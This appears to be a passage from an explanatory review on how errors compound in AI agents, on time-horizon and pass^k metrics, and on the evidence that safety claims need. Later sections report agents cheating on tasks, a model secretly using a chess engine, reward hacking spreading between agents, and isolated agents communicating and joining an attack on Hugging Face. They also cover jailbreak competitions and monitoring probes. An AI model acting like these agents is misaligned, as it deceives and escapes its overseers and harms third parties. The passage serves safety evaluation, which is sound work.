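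Errors that follow an earlier error lower the average accuracy per step but not the chance of a perfect run, as with the Sudoku model whose first mistake tended to cause others. Multiplying the averages would therefore underestimate how often perfect runs occur. A long history, by contrast, makes perfect runs less likely because it raises the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next step when no step has failed so far.

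Models that reason before answering did not have the problem with earlier errors. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain the result.

Reasoning also let models take many more steps in one turn. The measure was the largest number of words that a model could look up and add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models could not handle more than about six. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. This rate covers only the errors that remained in the final answer, since a model can check and correct its work before answering.

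### A million steps with voting

Correction can also come from outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

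The system asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained a strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, but not the rest of the history. This avoids the decline that Sinha and colleagues measured, and the error rate did stay stable as the researchers added disks. For each move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

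pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9% and a lead of two votes, the system would have about a 35% chance of getting all the moves right. With a lead of three, the chance would be 99.9%. The lead it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. At this accuracy, a task 1,000 times longer would need a lead only one vote larger.

These figures hold only if errors are independent across votes on the same move. Suppose instead that the model always got one move in 1,000 wrong and always got the others right. Its average accuracy would still be 99.9%, but voting would not help, and it would get about 1,000 moves in the puzzle wrong.

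Meyerson and colleagues looked for such moves by running the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled positions. No position produced an error in both runs. This rules out the extreme case, but such moves could still exist if they were rarer. If the model always failed on one move in 5,000, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 14% chance of containing none of those moves, while the full puzzle would contain about 200.

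The full run showed some dependence. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the researchers counted very long answers and repaired any answers in the wrong format. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

The system therefore discarded malformed answers and any longer than 750 tokens. The long ones were wrong about 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them barely changed the average accuracy. Discarding both kinds helped mostly by reducing, though not eliminating, moves with two wrong votes, which accuracy per step doesn't measure.

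With a required lead of three votes, the system completed the whole puzzle without an error. So a model with an ordinary error rate can complete a very long task, at least when someone supplies the strategy and divides the work into small steps. Many tasks aren't already divided this way, and on open-ended work it may be hard to tell whether two answers agree.

### Checking steps without a vote

Many systems check each step and retry it if it fails, instead of taking a vote. The main advantage, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, is that correct parts don't have to be redone. If a task has ten parts and a model has an even chance on each, only about one complete attempt in 1,000 gets them all right. Someone who could recognise each correct part and keep it would need only about two attempts per part.

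They also prove a limit on how often such a system fails. Suppose that, after any correct history, an attempt fails the check with probability at most r, and an accepted step is wrong with probability at most α. If the system allows R attempts per step, its chance of completing N steps correctly is at least

[(1 − rᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

The steps don't need to be independent for this to hold. Both limits apply at each step as long as all earlier steps were correct, so the chain rule of probability lets us multiply the lower bounds on each step's chance of success. With 100 steps, up to 12 attempts at each, a rejection rate of 50% and one error per 5,000 accepted steps, the chance of success is above 95.6%.

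Extra attempts make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't make accepted steps more reliable. As the number of attempts grows, the guaranteed chance of success approaches (1 − α)ᴺ, which is LeCun's formula with the checker's missed-error rate, α, in place of the model's own error rate. If α is 1%, the guarantee is only 37% over 100 steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also proves that occasional checks slow the build-up of errors, but it assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake.

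### When the product is a fair approximation

If any error in a chain means failure, multiplying the accuracies of the steps gives the exact chance of success, provided each accuracy is measured when all earlier steps were correct. Researchers usually have only average accuracies. Multiplying those is reasonable if they come from the full task, the steps or requirements have little in common that could make them fail together, and the system can't repair mistakes. The ten writing instructions came close to meeting these conditions, but the coding agents' rules did not.

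The product is also a safer estimate when errors are rare, because it is then close to the lowest possible whole-structure accuracy. With 33 checks and 86% accuracy on each, whole-structure accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 86%, and the product alone gives little indication of where in that range it is.

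## What do success rates on longer tasks and repeated runs reveal about correlated errors?

How an agent's success rate falls on longer tasks reveals little by itself about how its errors are related, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task reveal more, showing that failures concentrate in particular tasks. An agent's chance of succeeding on every run of a task is therefore usually much higher than its average success rate would suggest if its failures were independent.

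The chains in the previous section had steps that a program could check. Most work doesn't divide into steps like that, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a person would take to do it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, pays software engineers to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. In the usual version, the *log-logistic* curve, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

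S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. It measures task difficulty by how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent works.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

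The trend is more certain than any single horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment of human completion times tested. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

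The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

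### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has got. Its hazard rate is then constant, and its success rate is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon now works like a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a two-hour task, so it completes 25% of two-hour tasks. It completes 12.5% of three-hour tasks and 71% of half-hour ones. This is the independence prediction applied to minutes instead of elements, and it gives the same answer however the task is divided.

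The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He judged that his curve fitted the agents about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. If Ord's model is right, it suggests that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

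People succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their hazard were constant, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate at that length was above 20%.

### Do agents get safer as they go?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted *Weibull* curves to METR's data:

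S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ, the shape, sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant, as in Ord's model, if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates probably fall. If so, an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is more likely to get through the second, and its success rate on long tasks is higher than the product of its success rates on the parts.

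The table compares three curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon. With a slope of 0.83, the log-logistic curve falls exactly as fast as the Weibull curve at the one-hour mark.

| Curve | 10-minute tasks | 2-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 89% | 25% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 79% | 35% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.83 | 82% | 36% | 15% | 14 seconds |

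The Weibull and log-logistic curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly five. On very short tasks, the failure rate is roughly proportional to t^0.6 under the Weibull curve and to t^0.83 under the log-logistic one. Tasks must be far shorter for the failure rate to fall from 50% to 1%, and over that range the modest difference between the exponents has a large effect.

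The gap between the two curves' 99% horizons widens when success falls more slowly with length. It is about twelvefold if the curves are matched in the same way at the human shape of 0.37. It was twentyfold in Hamilton's own fits, where the Weibull curve gave the shorter horizon. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly favoured the Weibull as more plausible in advance, and he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. More data of the usual kind would not help much, because the example curves predict success rates of 99% and 97.5% on a 14-second task. Telling those apart would take many runs on many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could hide the difference.

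The log-logistic curve can also arise from a model without any hazard. The post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* assumes that only a task's hardest step matters, and that a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard one. In its model, the task is represented by n random numbers and the agent by m random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n). If n is proportional to the task's length, this is a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and the slope for people was 0.56.

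The post acknowledges that this account leaves out failures on easier steps, just as the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors. In a reply, Ord called his own model a first approximation that he expected others to beat.

### A falling curve from constant hazards

A success rate that falls slowly with task length doesn't prove that any agent's hazard falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. An agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 90% and each hour of a hard one with probability 10%, however far it has got. Its success rate is

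- (90% + 10%)/2 = 50% on one-hour tasks,
- (81% + 1%)/2 = 41% on two-hour tasks,
- (72.9% + 0.1%)/2 = 36.5% on three-hour tasks.

Within each task, the agent's chance of failing in any given hour is constant, but it appears to fall over time if these figures are treated as a single survival curve. On that curve, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving the first hour, an 82% chance of surviving the second if it survives the first, and an 89% chance of surviving the third if it survives the second. This happens because the agent rarely completes long hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

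Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a suitable mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, even lower than Hamilton's typical figure for agents.

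The general result uses a model in which each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of completing it is

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^w)

The number w is the shape within a single task, which determines whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with shape κ across tasks is compatible with every w from κ upwards. Hamilton's 0.6 therefore shows only that w is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. No amount of data with one run per task would narrow this down.

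The two explanations also have different practical implications. If the hazard really falls during a task, early progress makes an agent less likely to fail later. If tasks merely differ in difficulty, early progress only suggests that the task was easy. An agent that resumes a hard task from a correct halfway point would then face a hazard no lower than it was at the start.

### What a second run adds

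Running each task twice can separate these explanations. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent has an 81% chance of completing an easy one-hour task on both attempts and a 1% chance for a hard one, so pass^2 is 41%. If all tasks are instead equally difficult and the hazard falls within each one, the single-run success rates can still be 50%, 41% and 36.5%. Every one-hour task then has a 50% chance of success, so pass^2 is only 25%.

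In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^w) = exp(−Z(2^(1/w) t/s)^w)

This equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/w) times as long. If the hazard is constant (w = 1), pass^2 on one-hour tasks should match the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks, as it does in the example (41%). It should match the rate on tasks about 1.4 times as long if w is 2, and about 3.2 times as long if w is 0.6. Researchers can estimate w by measuring how much longer tasks must be for the single-run success rate to equal pass^2 on the shorter tasks.

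The estimate assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Interpreting w as a change in hazard during a task also requires what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the first part of a long task is as hard as that part would be as a separate short task.

Researchers usually can't tell from final outcomes whether the prefix assumption is false. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. It may get through the first hour of 80% of the two-hour tasks, then fail some of those in the second hour. Or the two-hour tasks may be harder from the start, and it may get through the first hour of only 65% of them. Both cases produce the same final scores, so no statistical method can distinguish them from those scores alone. The data would contradict the assumption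 only in unusual cases, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks.

### The same steps inside a longer task

To test the prefix assumption, Zhao used a task whose steps a program could check. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it had to multiply its last result by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version.

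The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 24-step and 48-step versions of 100 problems, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87.1%) of the short version and 573 of 800 runs (71.6%) of the long version. Its performance on these steps was better in the short version for 65 problems, better in the long version for 17, and equal for 18. Three more comparisons, on two new sets of problems, gave differences of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 percentage points.

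With the settings the model's developers recommend, most of the longer task's extra errors in the shared first 24 steps came near the end of those steps. When the first 18 steps were right, the model made a mistake in steps 19 to 24 1.8% of the time if the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% of the time if it continued to step 48.

Much of the effect came from the longer input. Zhao gave the model lists for either 24 or 48 steps and asked for only the first 24 results in both cases. The longer lists lowered accuracy on those 24 steps by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for all 48 results lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The instruction to stop at 24 seemed to help slightly, which is why the total drop was only 9.5 points. The model also wrote about 40% more when the lists were longer, so the errors may have come from looking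 up numbers in longer lists or from its longer reasoning.

The effect was larger on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which did tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the 96-step tasks. Longer lists accounted for about half of this drop, and asking for more results lowered accuracy by a further 11.4 points. The model gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 long runs. Even if all of those had been right on the first 48 steps, the difference would still be at least 22.8 points.

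Sinha and colleagues found that a long history of earlier turns lowers accuracy on later steps. Zhao found that the prospect of a longer task can lower accuracy on early steps. When Qwen3-8B received the correct 24th result and did the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task.

When the prefix assumption fails, it also distorts estimates of the hazard. In one of the Qwen3-8B experiments, comparing the final outcomes of short and long tasks gave a within-task shape of 5.2, while comparing checkpoints within the long runs gave 3.6. The hazard rose during the task by both measures, but comparing final outcomes exaggerated the rise. The tasks were arithmetic problems, so the distortion may be larger or smaller on METR's agent tasks.

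### METR's data with repeated runs

METR usually runs each agent several times on each task, so Zhao could apply the two-run method to two public releases of its data, with 170 and 228 tasks. Across more than 600 fits with different models and choices of tasks, none gave a 95% confidence interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. This doesn't rule out a falling hazard, and the fits aren't independent evidence because they reuse the same data.

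For the leading models, however, there was some evidence of a rising hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five models with horizons above 100 minutes indicated a rising hazard. The estimate for GPT-5 corresponds to a within-task shape of about 3.7. In the newer release, the intervals for nine of ten such models also indicated a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

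Other analyses that Zhao cites agree on the direction. Merlet Echavarría found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas it would be four times shorter if hazards were constant within tasks. An anonymous paper under review also estimated within-task shapes above 1 from METR's data.

But these shapes may not describe what happens during a task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, for example because they come with more files to read, the same method would show a rising hazard even if the hazard never rose within a run. Zhao's experiments make this a serious possibility. METR's data therefore give little support to Ord's revised view that hazards fall, but they don't establish that hazards rise.

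A benchmark that already repeats its runs could test this on realistic tasks with fairly little extra work. Its designers would need tasks of different lengths that begin the same way, and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed point.

### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs are also useful without any theory of hazards, because users often need an agent that succeeds every time. To estimate pass^k from n attempts at a task, c of them successful, researchers count the groups of k attempts in which all succeeded and divide by the number of possible groups:

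C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, both attempts succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so it scores 54% on pass^2 for that task. The overall pass^2 score is the average across tasks.

Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if every task has the same chance of success. Otherwise pass^k is higher, by the same inequality that makes perfect objects more common when some objects are harder than others. For two runs, the difference is exactly the variance of the success rate between tasks.

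*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks, such as reconciling accounts and making approved payments. Four models attempted each task eight times, and an attempt succeeded only if it met every requirement. The table covers the 25 tasks in which the agent also had to deal with a simulated employee.

| Model | Success rate | Success rate to the fourth power | Pass^4 | Tasks solved every time | Tasks never solved |
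|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 3.7% | 15.5% | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 3.3% | 28.6% | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 1.8% | 10.2% | 1 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 0 | 3 |

Gemini and Grok had the same success rate, but Gemini was about three times as likely to succeed four times in a row (pass^4), while Grok solved more of the tasks at least once. Opus had a slightly higher success rate than Sol but a much lower pass^4, because Sol's successes were concentrated in fewer tasks. With only 25 tasks, these rankings could change on a different set, and Rupawalla found the differences in average success inconclusive.

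The correlation between two runs of the same task summarises this. It is

(pass^2 − S²)/(S(1 − S))

where S is the average success rate. On these tasks it works out at about 0.75 for Sol and 0.12 for Grok. A value of 1 would mean that a model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, and 0 would mean that all tasks are equally hard for it.

Highly correlated runs add little information about the average success rate. Sol's 200 attempts, eight per task, give only about as much information as 32 independent ones, compared with about 110 for Grok. Sol's 95% interval is therefore wide, from 25.5% to 59.5%, while Grok's is 27.5% to 45.5%. More runs on the same tasks would barely narrow Sol's interval, so its evaluators would learn more from new tasks.

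### Why repeated runs agree

METR's data show the same kind of agreement. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by AI system and task, and found that 83% of the groups were unanimous, meaning that all runs succeeded or all failed. METR's usual type of curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent. That prediction is already high because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given system. Four independent runs are unanimous about 81% of the time when each has a 95% chance of success, but only 12.5% of the time when each has a 50% chance.

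The gap between 60% and 83% could arise without one run influencing another. The prediction assumes that an AI system has the same chance of success on all tasks that take people equally long, but differences in difficulty between those tasks would also make runs agree more often. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give each task its own difficulty in their preferred model. They also use a beta-binomial distribution to allow for further agreement between runs, since a task may be easier or harder for a particular system than that system's general ability would suggest.

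Runs could also agree because they share a temporary fault, such as a broken server. Zhao tested for this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Averaged over all models, runs from the same batch were no more likely to succeed together, although the test would often have missed a small effect.

Some agreement comes from a model making the same mistake repeatedly. In one of the Bank-World tasks, agents had to refund a customer for two returned payments and charge the processing fees. All four models often subtracted the fees from the refund and then charged them again, and this happened in 27 of 32 attempts. In 23 of those, the customer received the same wrong amount, $344.20 too little. Voting between attempts worked well on the Towers of Hanoi, but here it would have chosen that amount.

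## Which level of accuracy should support a safety claim?

The right level depends on what would make the claim false. One leaked password disproves the claim that a model never leaks passwords, but the claim that it rarely leaks them could still be true after many leaks.

| Claim | What would make it false | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | It has no information about X that it uses | Element scores, plus tests that edit the activations |
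| The model rarely does X | More failures than the stated rate | A failure rate per response, run or deployment |
| The model never does X | One failure | A proof that covers every case |
| One of several checks will catch X | One case that every check misses | The rate at which all the checks miss together |

The claim that a model represents something needs the least evidence. Researchers who edited single squares in Othello-GPT showed that the model uses information about the board, but not that it gets whole boards right. Similarly, one success is enough to show that a model can write working attack code, even if its average score is low.

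It is much harder to show that a model lacks a hidden aim or a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. If much of a model remains unexplained, good explanations of some of its features can't establish that it has no hidden aims. A low average score is weak evidence that a model can't do something dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success.

### How rare is "rarely"?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026 its figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one case of cheating in n runs is

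1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

Over 500 runs, the agent has about a 98% chance of cheating at least once, with four cases expected. To reduce that chance to 1% or less, a company would need an agent that cheats in no more than about one run in 50,000.

The formula treats each run as an element and the deployment as the whole structure, so it can go wrong in the same ways as any other prediction that assumes independence. The 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios. Astra might cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

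This difference hardly matters to a company that spreads 500 runs evenly over all 25 kinds of task, because its chance of seeing at least one case of cheating is 98% or 99% either way. It matters a lot to a company with only one kind of task. If cheating is spread evenly, that company still has a 98% chance of seeing it. If cheating is concentrated in one kind of task, there is only a one in 25 chance that the company has that kind, but if it does, it should expect about 100 cases instead of four.

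Behaviour can depend strongly on the scenario. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, that a chess game would test its ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. With only five attempts, the true rate of engine use could still be as high as 45%, but the drop from 100% is clear. Hoang also argues that the original wording was ambiguous, in which case the first 20 attempts may not count as cheating.

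An estimate of how often a model will misbehave in deployment should therefore come from conditions that resemble deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's attempt at this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. A grading model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

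The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The chance of at least one case in 500 independent responses is less than 1% at the predicted rate and 16% at the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering could reduce.

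They also expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of responses. At that rate, a billion responses would contain 30,000 cases. Because the graders judged only single responses, the results don't directly show how many whole conversations contain misbehaviour.

### When one agent's failure leads to others

Agents that can see each other's work may not fail independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

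In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents.

Those two figures alone don't prove that cheating spread, since neighbours might cheat for a shared reason. But other experiments changed only what an agent saw, and adding one accepted cheat to the record of teammates' work raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

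Cheating can spread from one agent to another. In small teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Suppose ten agents work one after another at these rates, and each sees only the previous agent's work. On average, 17% of them will cheat. If they cheated independently at that rate, only 16% of groups would have no cheating. When cheating spreads, 66% of groups have none, but the rest average about five cheats each. As with other positively correlated errors, fewer groups fail, but the failures are larger.

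A larger case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For someone estimating how often such attacks happen, this is closer to one observation than to 700.

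Tests of single agents would miss this kind of risk. If agents will share files or messages in deployment, evaluators should test whole groups and report the share of groups with any failure and how far each failure spread.

### Failures too rare to see in a test

If n independent runs contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

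*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) shows how much a small test can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

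Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also drew responses from a deliberately unsafe version of each model. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. However, rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

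Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures among far more queries than they test. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one independent response, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

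With a million queries at one in a million each, this is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues found that when the number of queries rises tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability often shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecast is 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

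One test used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts based on 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 queries in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but a tenfold error could still change whether a model appears to meet a strict limit.

The forecasts have other weaknesses. They rely on only the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual queries can change the result. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because counting every possible harmful answer would have required much more computation. The method also assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries, whereas real attackers change tactics when an attack fails. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a different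 approach, which is to train the model so that forecasts of its most extreme risks become more accurate.

Another method divides a rare failure into less rare stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep those that produce the most severe behaviour. They generate similar prompts, keep the worst of those, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, by the chain rule four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to extremely long and repetitive answers. The probability holds only for the method's artificial prompts, and they warn against reading it as a rate for deployment.

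A claim that a model never fails is even harder to defend when people are trying to make it fail. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, participants made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. The most resistant model failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 against that model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

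But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Some participants may have had better methods, and others may have tried only a few times. A rate per attempt can't separate these explanations, so it is a poor guide to what one skilled and persistent attacker could do.

As with circuits, sampling can't support a claim of "never". That takes a proof, which holds only for the inputs and conditions it covers.

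### From token scores to a verdict on a response

Developers also use detectors to catch failures as they happen. Many of these detectors are probes that score every token, and developers must then combine the scores into one verdict on the whole response. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines several ways to do this, including the mean score, the maximum score, and the highest mean over any fixed-length run of tokens. The table applies these three methods to invented responses of 740 tokens, in which an ordinary token scores 0.05.

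| Response | Maximum | Mean | Highest ten-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores throughout | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| One harmless token scores 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.14 |
| Ten harmful tokens in a row score 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.062 | 0.95 |
| Every token scores 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The maximum catches the short harmful passage, but it gives the same score to a response with one misleading token. Neither the passage nor the token changes the mean much. The mean works best when weak evidence is spread over the whole response. A ten-token window separates the harmful passage from the misleading token, but it would dilute a harmful passage of one or two tokens.

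When a response is scored by its highest token score, longer responses are more likely to cause false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless response of 740 tokens has a 52% chance of triggering at least one. False alarms probably cluster in some responses, which would lower that figure. Even so, a threshold that works well on short responses may flag too many long ones.

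In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise *hallucinations*, such as names, dates and citations that a model has made up. They gave each item the score of its highest-scoring token, because a phrase like "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits. Their best probes caught about 70% of made-up items while wrongly flagging 10% of real ones.

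These rates are per item. If errors were independent, a response with 20 real items and no made-up ones would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. In a response with three made-up items, the probe would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. Flagging a whole response whenever any item is flagged therefore makes misses rarer and false alarms much more common.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop a model from answering short factual questions whenever any token's score crossed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

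Labeling errors compound in the same way. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to decide which items were made up. In a check on texts with known errors, the model wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct items. At that rate, if the mistakes were independent, only about 3% of fully correct 20-item responses would have no items flagged. The labels may be good enough to train a probe on single items, but they would be a poor basis for counting responses without any hallucination.

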